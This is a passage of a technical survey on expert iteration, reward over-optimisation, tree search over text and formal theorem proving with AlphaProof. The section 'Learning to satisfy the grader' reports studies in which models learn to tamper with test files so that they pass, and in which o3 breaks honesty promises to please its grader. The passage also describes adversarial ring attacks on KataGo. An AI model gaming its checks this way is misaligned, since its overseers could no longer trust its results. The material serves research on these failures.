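| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 74% |
| 3 | 1 million | 22% |
| 4 | 100 million | −43% |

The last two rows go beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested, and real imitation is less exact, so the table shows a tendency rather than a forecast. The tendency arises because a score leaves something to select for in every round, whereas a fixed yes-or-no verifier does not.

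### Policy gradients with wrong rewards

Gao and colleagues also optimised the same reward models with PPO. The true score again rose and then fell, but its peak was higher than with best-of-n selection. PPO moved much further from the starting model before reaching that peak. Penalising that distance had about the same effect as stopping training earlier.

For yes-or-no rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified version of GRPO in which answers are either good or bad. The direction of learning depends only on the sign of

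J = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

In the opening example, J is 0.98, so bad answers become rarer whether the model starts at 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. This result matches filtering with independent errors, and it also depends on the error rates staying fixed as the model changes.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction using errors that occur naturally in weak test suites. As predicted, wrong programs that passed the tests did not make up a growing share overall. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks. Training can therefore keep rewarding the same mistakes on some tasks even when the average looks acceptable.

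### Training on majority votes

Filtering by majority vote keeps only the model's most common answer to each problem. If the correct answer has probability 0.30 and the most common wrong one 0.35, one round of exact imitation lowers the success rate from 30 per cent to 0. If the correct answer is the most common, the rate rises to 100 per cent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that policy gradient training that rewards agreement with the majority vote gradually brings the success rate to the same 0 or 100 per cent.

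Policy gradient training on majority votes works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave each answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer among 32 samples. After training on MATH or past AIME problems, the model's best results on other competitions matched those from training with the answer key.

On a larger set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model began writing nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question, and its measured reward jumped. Giving the same answer to every question maximizes this reward. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

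*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the early success. Each update combines the gradients from many problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in its output. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems. The update based on majority votes still increased the expected *true* reward on 82 per cent of them, because gradients from the other problems in the batch moved the model in a useful direction.

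This works only if the errors in the votes are unrelated to one another. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of the correct labels at random, the update became smaller but kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, the update lost its original direction. A collapsed model that gives the same answer to every question is an extreme case of such a shared error. Even without a collapse, training on true labels gave better final results.

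### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model can also learn to pass a check without solving the problem. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the problem or by rewriting the test. A hidden check records which it did.

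In the first stage, the researchers filtered about 16,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2 per cent of these, o4-mini had tampered with the test or the problem, as it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution. Models fine-tuned on this set still almost never cheated.

The second stage was GRPO, with passing the test as the main reward. Several of the fine-tuned models began to cheat within 100 steps, and two eventually did so in over 96 per cent of cases. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after training on the contaminated data. The filter had let through a rare behaviour, which policy gradient training then made dominant in some models.

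Repeated filtering could do the same more slowly. If honest attempts at new problems succeed half the time and tampering always works, each round of exact filtering doubles the odds of tampering. A tampering share of 1.2 per cent would then exceed one half in the seventh round.

Cheating is a simpler problem when a hidden check can detect it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows what it believes the grader wants when this conflicts with what its developers want. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

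Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The average over 14 coding evaluations also moved towards what the grader rewards, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

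More accurate grading would not necessarily remove this tendency. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that aims for its approval and one that aims to do the task write equally acceptable answers, so a filter would keep both sets of answers. However, Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, so their measurements do not show how strongly filtering alone produces this tendency.

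### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go the final result is exact, but the search relies on a value network, which can be wrong. Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick and trained a second adversary against KataGo, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. The adversary used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is usually above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

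Amateurs beat the adversary, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games online against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help.

Self-play had not taught KataGo to defend against this, probably because an opponent with the same blind spot rarely tries to exploit it. KataGo's developer then started a small share of self-play games from ring positions. After this change, the original adversary lost nearly every game, but a retrained version won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it.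 The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how often ring attacks won; one figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
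| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

The rows involve different attackers, so comparing them does not show which defence is strongest. None of the programs was safe from a newly trained attacker, although people can easily learn to defend against all of these ring attacks. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, and suggest training against a wider variety of opponents.

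In each row with two figures, more search reduced the attacker's wins, so search corrects the error, but very inefficiently. The undefended KataGo still lost 72 per cent of its games at 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Averaging more evaluations does little when the value network makes the same mistake in all of them. Search corrects the error once the tree reaches the capture, because the network then evaluates positions without the captured stones.

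Search can also exploit errors in the network's estimates. Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search did this when it tried every move, and it played worse than the network alone. The more alternatives a search considers, the more likely it is to pick an overrated one. Looking further ahead makes it more likely to reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the estimate. Best-of-n selection by a reward model only adds alternatives, since drawing more samples never reveals the true score. For the same reason, searches over text that use learned scores can become less accurate as they grow.

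Games also have an advantage during training, because each loss to a ring attack helps correct the value network, although it is difficult to find enough different attacks. A test suite that misses a bug passes code containing it every time, so more training data of the same kind only reinforces the bug.

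## Tree search over text

AlphaZero's search uses its network to propose moves and evaluate positions. A language model can likewise propose continuations of a text and, with extra training, estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed, so MCTS can run on text with few changes. The usual alternative is to sample several complete answers and keep the best one, but Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi argue in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* that this fails to capture how problem-solving branches and explores. A fair test has to give both methods the same amount of compute, because sampling also improves when it can generate more text.

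### Building the tree

The rules of Go define what a move is and which moves are legal. For text, designers have to decide both, and they usually make each step a line or a sentence. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026), for example, each step ends at a new line. Longer steps make the tree shallower, but no program can list every possible line. The search instead samples a fixed number of lines at each node, treats them as the legal moves and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The number of lines sampled at each node is the width of the tree.

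The search also needs a value for each unfinished answer. It can use a value network, such as the one Ugadiarov and colleagues trained on the results of 51 sampled solutions per problem. It can also let the model finish the answer and check the result, or prompt the model to rate its confidence in the latest step.

The puzzle Game24 gives four numbers and asks for an expression that equals 24 and uses each number once. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, the only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which takes three lines of calculation. Suppose the program samples these four first lines from a model:

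| First line | Numbers left | Model's probability | Prior in the tree | Estimated value | Can reach 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 24, 3, 8 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.3 | No |
| 8 + 8 = 16 | 16, 3, 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 9, 8, 8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.2 | No |
| 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 | 8/3, 3, 8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Yes |

The most attractive first step produces 24 but can't lead to a solution, because it leaves a 3 and an 8, and no calculation combines them with the 24 to make 24 again.

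The search uses AlphaZero's selection formula, here with c = 1 and a value of 0 for untried lines. With the values in the table, it first tries 8 ÷ 3 after about 60 simulations, because it keeps returning to the lines that look better. It would take about 16 if the three dead ends had estimated values of 0.

When the search tries 8 ÷ 3, it samples continuations of that line. One of them is 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, which leaves 1/3 and 8, and then 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24 completes the solution. The checker returns 1, and the program adds it to the totals of all three lines. If the three simulations through 8 ÷ 3 returned 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the average for 8 ÷ 3 is now 0.43, higher than that of any other first line, so later simulations concentrate on it.

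In such a short puzzle, the search soon reaches the end of the other branches too, and their averages fall. In a 50-line solution, the search may have to rely on the estimates for much longer.

The search could find the solution only because 8 ÷ 3 was among the four sampled first lines, which happens 15 per cent of the time. If the model then writes the right second line with probability 0.2 and the right third line with probability 0.9, a tree of width 4 contains the solution about 9 per cent of the time. More simulations do not raise this chance, because they revisit the same lines.

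Independent sampling does better here. Each complete answer is correct with probability 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0072, so 96 answers have a 50 per cent chance of including a correct one. A width of 32 would raise the tree's limit to 73 per cent, but each expansion would then take 32 lines. Generating the same 288 lines as the 96 sampled answers would allow only nine expansions.

Once the search has solved the puzzle, the apprentice can learn from it in several ways:

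- *The solution.* The apprentice imitates the three correct lines, as in sample-and-filter. This ignores everything else in the tree.
- *Visit counts.* At each node, the apprentice learns to predict each line's share of the visits, as in AlphaZero.
- *Preferences.* DPO makes 8 ÷ 3 more likely relative to 3 × 8 as the first line.
- *Advantages.* A policy gradient weights each line by its advantage, which the program estimates from the answers below that line in the tree.

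### DeepSeek's failed attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing the R1 model. The researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, and used MCTS with a pretrained value model to find answers to a set of questions. They then trained both models on the resulting question-answer pairs and repeated the process. They concluded that search with a pretrained value model can improve a model's answers, but that repeated rounds of search and training are much harder to get working. They added that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable. They published no measurements of these runs and no comparison with sampling that used the same amount of compute.

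The size of the search space, one reason given for the difficulty of tree search over text, is not a convincing explanation on its own. The space grows exponentially with the length of a text and is far larger than in chess, but independent sampling explores the same space and still finds correct answers. In the Game of 24, the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8 has only 14 possible first calculations, yet a narrow tree usually misses the right one.

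DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node because the space was so large. The model could then get stuck in local optima, limited to the best of the options it already had. This is the width problem from the puzzle, and it explains how a tree can do worse than sampling. A program could probably fix this by sampling new lines at nodes it visits often, or by writing complete answers first and branching from those.

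The value model is the more serious difficulty. It guides every step of the search, and the training loop stalls if it does not improve. AlphaGo's value network improved as training went on, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text and found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues' measurements of PPO's value network also suggest that the differences between steps may be smaller than the value model's errors.

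The search rule may also have been part of the problem. In a post quoted by the news aggregator Feedbagel, Ayush Tambde credits Finbarr Timbers with suggesting that DeepSeek had trouble because it used UCT instead of PUCT, the type of rule that AlphaZero uses. With 24 candidate lines and 50 simulations, UCT would use almost half of its simulations to try each first line once. However, the published account does not name the selection rule, PUCT can also fail on text, and a poor rule would not explain why the value model was hard to train.

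### When a larger search gives worse answers

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style search with PUCT on GSM8K and Game24, using Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, fine-tuned on each task. They compared this search with ReSCALE, their own version of it, which uses the same language model and value network. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over several settings of width, depth and number of simulations.

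| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search was less accurate with the largest budget than with the smallest. On Game24, its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points from the medium budget to the large one, not much more than the variation between settings.

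In the trees that led to wrong answers, the search had spent most of its visits on a few lines. It favours the next line with the most visits, so a larger budget reinforced early mistakes. The trap 3 × 8 = 24 could have this effect in the puzzle.

ReSCALE takes its Gumbel sampling and sequential halving from Gumbel AlphaZero, which guarantees improvement if the values are correct. Given 24 simulations for the puzzle's four first lines, sequential halving would visit each line three times, drop two, and visit the other two six more times each. The line 8 ÷ 3 would get three visits within the first 12 simulations instead of waiting for about 60, but it would still be dropped if those visits did not show that it was good. On GSM8K with 50 simulations, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

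These results support the general objection that the search rule matters, since ReSCALE improved accuracy without better value estimates. But they count against the specific remedy, because the PUCT rule failed.

As a sampling baseline, Ugadiarov and colleagues drew 32 complete answers and kept the one the value network scored highest. This method scored 53.4 per cent on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens per problem and 54.1 per cent on Game24 with 2,500. Both tree searches did slightly better on GSM8K with fewer tokens, and about 30 points better on Game24 with a similar number of tokens. This is strong evidence for tree search on Game24, a puzzle with short steps and few sensible options.

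The sampling method was run at only one token budget, so its accuracy with 16,000 tokens is unknown. Larger searches also helped little on GSM8K, where using at least eight times as many tokens raised ReSCALE's accuracy by 3.3 points. The model was not trained on what the search found, so the experiment tests the search as an expert but does not test the full expert iteration loop.

### Training on what the search finds

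Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, ran the full loop of search and training with Mistral-7B. In each round, the current model explores solutions with a PUCT search. At each depth of the tree, the program pairs the highest-value line with the lowest-value one, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better line. The next round uses the new model for the search.

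Accuracy rose from 75.9 to 80.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.9 to 32.2 per cent on MATH. With comparable compute, Xie and colleagues also tested a version that sampled whole answers and built preference pairs from them. It reached 32.9 per cent on MATH, slightly higher than tree search. On the science question sets ARC-Challenge and SciQ, tree search scored about 1 point higher. So most of the gain seems to come from preference training on the model's own answers, which does not require a tree.

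The values in this search combined the final result with the model's confidence in each step. The model had access to a reference answer when it evaluated a step. Without the reference, the chance that a correct answer on MATH received a higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 77 to 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The search therefore relied on reference answers for its values and could not work the same way on new questions without known answers.

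Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *TreeRL* that plain MCTS produced at least one correct answer to fewer problems than independent sampling did with the same number of generated tokens. They therefore designed a tree search that starts from complete answers. Their method generates six answers to a problem, finds the two tokens in each answer where the model was least certain, and generates two new endings from each of those points, for a total of 6 + 6 × 2 × 2 = 30 answers. The branches often start at words such as "Since", "But" and "Wait", where the reasoning can change direction.

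The new endings reuse the text before the branch, so 30 answers take about as many tokens as 16 independent ones. The table shows the share of 500 competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved at least once:

| Method | Answers | Tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 16 | 19,858 | 52.4% |
| Branching at random points | 30 | 24,213 | 54.8% |
| Branching at uncertain points | 30 | 22,268 | 56.9% |
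| Independent sampling | 64 | 79,367 | 67.4% |
| Branching at uncertain points | 136 | 77,768 | 71.0% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the tree solved more problems with slightly fewer tokens.

Hou and colleagues then used the tree for policy gradient training. The value V of a line is the share of correct answers among those that contain it. The line's training weight is

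[ (V − V_root) + (V − V_parent) ] / √n

where V_root is the share of correct answers in the whole tree, V_parent is the value of the previous line, and n is the number of answers that contain the line. For example, suppose 30 per cent of all answers are correct, the previous line has a value of 0.4, and two of the four answers that contain the current line are correct. The weight is then (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. The division by √n keeps lines that appear in many answers from dominating the update.

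Training with the tree averaged 44.5 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6 per cent for training with 16 independent answers. The two runs generated about the same number of tokens, but the tree run trained on almost twice as many answers. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 answers from each tree, the average fell to 41.3 per cent. The tree may therefore help mainly by producing more training data per generated token. Assigning credit to individual lines also helped, since leaving out the comparison with the previous line lowered the score by 1.3 points. Generating the tree took about twice as long as independent sampling, because current software handles many separate answers more efficiently.

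*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods by GPU hours, which also count training. It cites rStar-Math, another 2025 system for small models, as an example of earlier tree search that evaluates individual steps. Wu, Xuan and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Searching every problem would have taken too long, so the program first samples four answers to each and searches only the problems where all four are wrong. It scores each final answer in the tree +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, then passes the scores back up the tree, so it needs no value network. If every final answer in the tree is wrong, it uses the one the model was most confident in as a negative example. Later rounds can reuse correct solutions found by earlier searches.

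The search also differs from MCTS by comparing all the unexpanded nodes in the tree and extending the most promising one, rather than starting each simulation at the root. On about 1,200 very hard problems, this raised the average score from −0.82 with UCT to −0.65, equivalent to going from 9 to 17.5 per cent correct. Each tree still took about 18 minutes.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary training here means variants of GRPO with independent samples.

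| Further training | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.70% |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

With equal compute, DeepSearch scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary training, which still trailed when given more than five times the GPU hours. However, the comparison is between complete training recipes, so the selection of hard problems and the reuse of solutions may account for part of the lead.

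A plain version of the search made the model worse, lowering its average to 60.27 per cent. Most of the recovery came from changing how the program turned scores into training weights, which raised the average to 62.32 per cent. The new way of choosing nodes added the remaining 0.63 points. The researchers evaluated each change on the same six benchmarks, so the final figure may be slightly optimistic if the benchmark results guided the design.

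### A language model that searches in chess

The experiments on mathematics leave open whether language models are poorly suited to tree search or merely lack reliable value estimates. Chess is a useful test case because a model can play it as text and a chess program can supply good value estimates for training.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on games written as text, using the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models. A typical chess example contains a position followed by some or all of the legal moves, each with Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning. The model learns to write these moves and values itself.

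In the first of two methods, external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS with PUCT and calls the model at each new position. The model provides the values, and the program calculates the prior from them. In chess, the model also writes the next position, lists the legal moves and recognises the end of the game, so the program does not need the rules of chess coded in. The model predicted positions and legal moves correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, even on random boards unlike those in real games. When its output does not fit the required format, the search avoids that branch.

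| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The absolute ratings are rough, because Schultz and colleagues estimated them on a scale for fast games and the versions with search were too slow to play at that speed. They describe the program as reaching grandmaster level with about 100 to 1,000 simulations. But the model alone was already about as strong as an earlier grandmaster-level network that plays without search, so search improved an already strong player.

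Each increase in simulations improved play, whereas Ugadiarov and colleagues' PUCT search eventually lost accuracy on GSM8K. Search with 100 simulations also added 244 Elo in Connect Four and 171 in Hex, but these gains are inflated because the versions without search used a cruder method of reading the model's values. In Hex, a game engine supplied the rules.

In the second method, internal search, the model writes out the whole search in one continuous output, with no outside program controlling it. Schultz and colleagues built small search trees from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, wrote the trees out as text and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model writes a position's best moves, the replies to each and the resulting values, then chooses its move.

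In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the replies to its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Playing strength rose as the model wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. The trees had the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. Reasoning models also try and abandon approaches within one long text, though without such a fixed format.

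Neither method is expert iteration, because the external search never produced training data for the model, and the trees for internal search came from Stockfish's evaluations instead of the model's own.

### Values for open-ended text

The chess results make it unlikely that language models are the basic obstacle, since a model of the usual design can guide a search well and even write one out. But values may not be the only difference. Chess has a short, complete list of legal moves, so the search does not need a width limit that might leave out the correct move. A single chess move can also turn a winning position into a losing one, and such large differences are easier to learn than the small effects of most lines in a mathematical solution.

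In mathematics, TreeRL and DeepSearch finish answers and check them instead of using a learned value. This makes the values more trustworthy but takes more computation than using a value network, as AlphaZero does. In this respect, both methods are closer to sampling with a filter than to AlphaZero.

A letter, a piece of advice or an essay may have no final answer to check. Schultz and colleagues call designing good value functions for general conversation an open question. *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that methods that use more computation per answer have been tested mainly in areas with clear criteria, such as coding and mathematics. The paper uses MCTS to train both a language model and its reward model for open-domain question answering.

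Such a search relies on a learned judge, so over-optimisation is again a risk. In their work on reasoning, DeepSeek's researchers tried step scorers and struggled to define a step, to decide whether an intermediate step was correct, and to stop a model from exploiting the scorer during training. They found the scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

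Formal proof is a more favourable setting for tree search, because a proof checker can reject an invalid step as soon as the search generates it. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined such a checker with tree search.

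## Formal proof with tree search and a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A user builds a proof with tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. A tactic corresponds to a move in a game, and the proof state, which lists the known facts and the open goals, corresponds to a position. Tactics are written as text, so a language model can generate them.

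### A proof in two moves

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give an example with a very short proof. The theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
example : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

| After | Known | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | ∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
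| `intro P Q h` | h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `simp [h]` | – | Nothing |

The first tactic names the two statements and the assumption. The second uses the assumption to simplify the goal, leaving nothing to prove. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that users have to trust, then checks the resulting proof.

Instead of `simp`, a prover could have used the tactic `constructor`, which splits Q ∧ P into two goals, Q and P. Each goal needs its own tactic, and the theorem is proved only when both goals are proved.

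Lean supplies three of the four things that expert iteration gets from games. It computes exactly which state follows from a tactic, lets a program save any state and return to it later, and gives an exact result for a finished proof. It lacks an opponent of matching strength. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, name this as one of two main obstacles to using the methods of board games. The other is that there are infinitely many possible tactics, since a tactic can contain any formula, such as an intermediate claim. A search therefore has to sample tactics from a language model, just as tree searches over text sample lines.

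Lean also checks the quality of each step only partially. It rejects invalid tactics immediately but does not show whether a valid one helps. If the goal is "x > 0 or y > 0" and only x > 0 is known, the tactic `right` reduces the goal to y > 0. Lean accepts this, but y > 0 cannot be proved from what is known. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) reports that such dead ends are common and use up much of the search, whereas a weak move in chess or Go does not always lose the game.

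### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

OpenAI's GPT-f introduced the approach that most later search-based provers follow. A language model proposes tactics, and a best-first search selects the next proof state to expand. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) explains that the search always expands the state with the highest total log probability of the tactics leading to it. A state reached by one tactic with probability 0.2 comes before a state reached by three tactics with probability 0.5 each, because 0.5³ is 0.125.

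Polu and colleagues made this search the expert in an expert iteration loop. In each round, the search tries to prove every training statement, expanding up to 512 states and sampling 8 tactics at each. The apprentice then trains on the tactics from all the proofs found so far, starting from the same base model each time. It also learns to estimate how many tactics a goal still needs, and this estimate replaces the log probability as the guide for later searches. Goals that a successful search visited but did not prove count as infinitely far from a proof, so the apprentice also learns from probable dead ends.

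The clearest evidence for the loop comes from 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The model started with proofs for only 100 easy ones. At the highest level, repeated search with a fixed model never found a proof, while expert iteration proved 6 of the 800 statements. Training on proofs of easier problems had made harder ones solvable, as in the arithmetic experiments described earlier.

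The gains were smaller on miniF2F, a benchmark whose test set has 244 competition problems. Expert iteration raised the share solved within 64 attempts from 33.6 to 36.6 per cent, or about seven more problems. Its training statements included 327 practice problems translated by hand.

HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta, replaced best-first search with a method similar to MCTS. Each simulation picks a tactic for every open subgoal, so it covers a partial proof instead of a single path. The value of a goal is the estimated chance of proving it. The search multiplies the values of subgoals that must all succeed, so two subgoals with values of 0.9 and 0.2 have a combined value of 0.18.

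With 64 attempts per problem, this method solved 41.0 per cent of the miniF2F test set. That model had also trained on the statements in miniF2F's validation set, but not their proofs. A model that used Polu and colleagues' training problems instead reached 40.6 per cent, which is a fairer comparison with their 36.6 per cent. It also took somewhat less computation to train.

Lample and colleagues used theorems in Metamath, a simpler proof language, to test what the apprentice should imitate. One version learned how strongly the search favoured each possible step at every frequently visited goal, as AlphaZero does. Another learned only from the shortest proof found in each successful search. On statements also used as practice problems, the first version solved 51.6 per cent within eight attempts and the second solved 68.6 per cent. On new theorems the gap was much smaller, with the first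 solving 54.4 per cent and the second 57.4 per cent.

Visit counts may be less useful in formal proof than in Go because a completed proof already shows which tactics worked. A Go search rarely reaches the end of the game, so visit counts are the best available evidence of which moves are good.

### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's loop to Lean on a far larger scale. Its network is a 3-billion-parameter transformer that takes the proof state as input. Its policy output proposes tactics, and its value output estimates how far the state is from a proof.

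Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a goal splits into independent subgoals, the value depends only on the subgoal that needs the most tactics. If one subgoal needs 2 more tactics and another needs 7, the value is −7 rather than −9. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages splits into subgoals of similar difficulty.

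An ordinary node in the tree is proved if one tactic succeeds, but a node with several subgoals is proved only if all of them are. Among those subgoals, the search favours the one that looks hardest. The subgoals are like an opponent's replies in Go, where a move is only as good as its result against the best reply.

When the search reaches a new state, it samples six tactics, runs them in Lean, discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then chooses among the rest with a version of AlphaZero's formula:

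Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) ), with Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1)

V(s, a) is the negative of the number of tactics needed to prove the goal if the next tactic is a. With γ = 0.99, Q is 1 for a tactic that completes the proof, 0.91 for one that begins a ten-tactic proof, and 0.61 for one that begins a fifty-tactic proof.

Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which nearly removes the effect of the policy's probabilities from the formula. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets a factor of 0.997, and one with probability 0.0001 gets 0.955. The policy therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it samples.

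A search limited to six tactics per state could miss the right one however long it ran, like the narrow tree in the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8. AlphaProof avoids this by sampling six more tactics at a state whenever

n ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6

where n is the number of times it has already sampled there and N is the number of visits. The second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800, so only the most heavily visited states get more options.

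AlphaProof keeps growing one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations, without committing to a tactic. A Go program, by contrast, has to commit to a move and then search again from the next position.

### What AlphaProof learns from

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and a human-written tactic from Mathlib, Lean's main library. In the reinforcement learning stage, AlphaProof searched for proofs of millions of statements and trained on the ones it found. At each state in a proof, the policy learns to predict the proof's next tactic, and the value function learns to predict the return, which is minus the length of the longest remaining branch.

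Failed searches add no training data, and neither do the unsuccessful branches of successful ones. AlphaProof's apprentice therefore imitates verified solutions, whereas AlphaZero's learns visit counts. This resembles sample-and-filter, except that a tree search finds the solutions. Training only on solutions is consistent with Lample and colleagues' result on training targets. It also means that the value output is never trained on dead ends, unlike in the two earlier systems.

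The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Formal-imo contains 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from the Putnam Competition for undergraduates. A TPU is a Google processor for AI.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
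| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Test-time training continues to train the network on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Hubert and colleagues present it as a way to solve problems that more search cannot, but they did not run search alone for as long. Increasing search from 2 minutes to 12 hours of TPU time added 10.5 points on formal-imo. If search kept gaining at that rate for each tenfold increase, it would reach about 56 per cent with 500 TPU days, close to the 58.3 per cent from test-time training. Gains from search often shrink as the search grows, so the real advantage of training is probably larger than this difference of about 2 points.

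With 500 TPU days per problem, AlphaProof solved, on formal-imo, 75.7 per cent of the number theory problems and 72.6 per cent of the algebra problems, but only 20.3 per cent of the combinatorics problems.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition, after experts had translated them into Lean. Each took two to three days of test-time training. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal.

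### How the network absorbs the search

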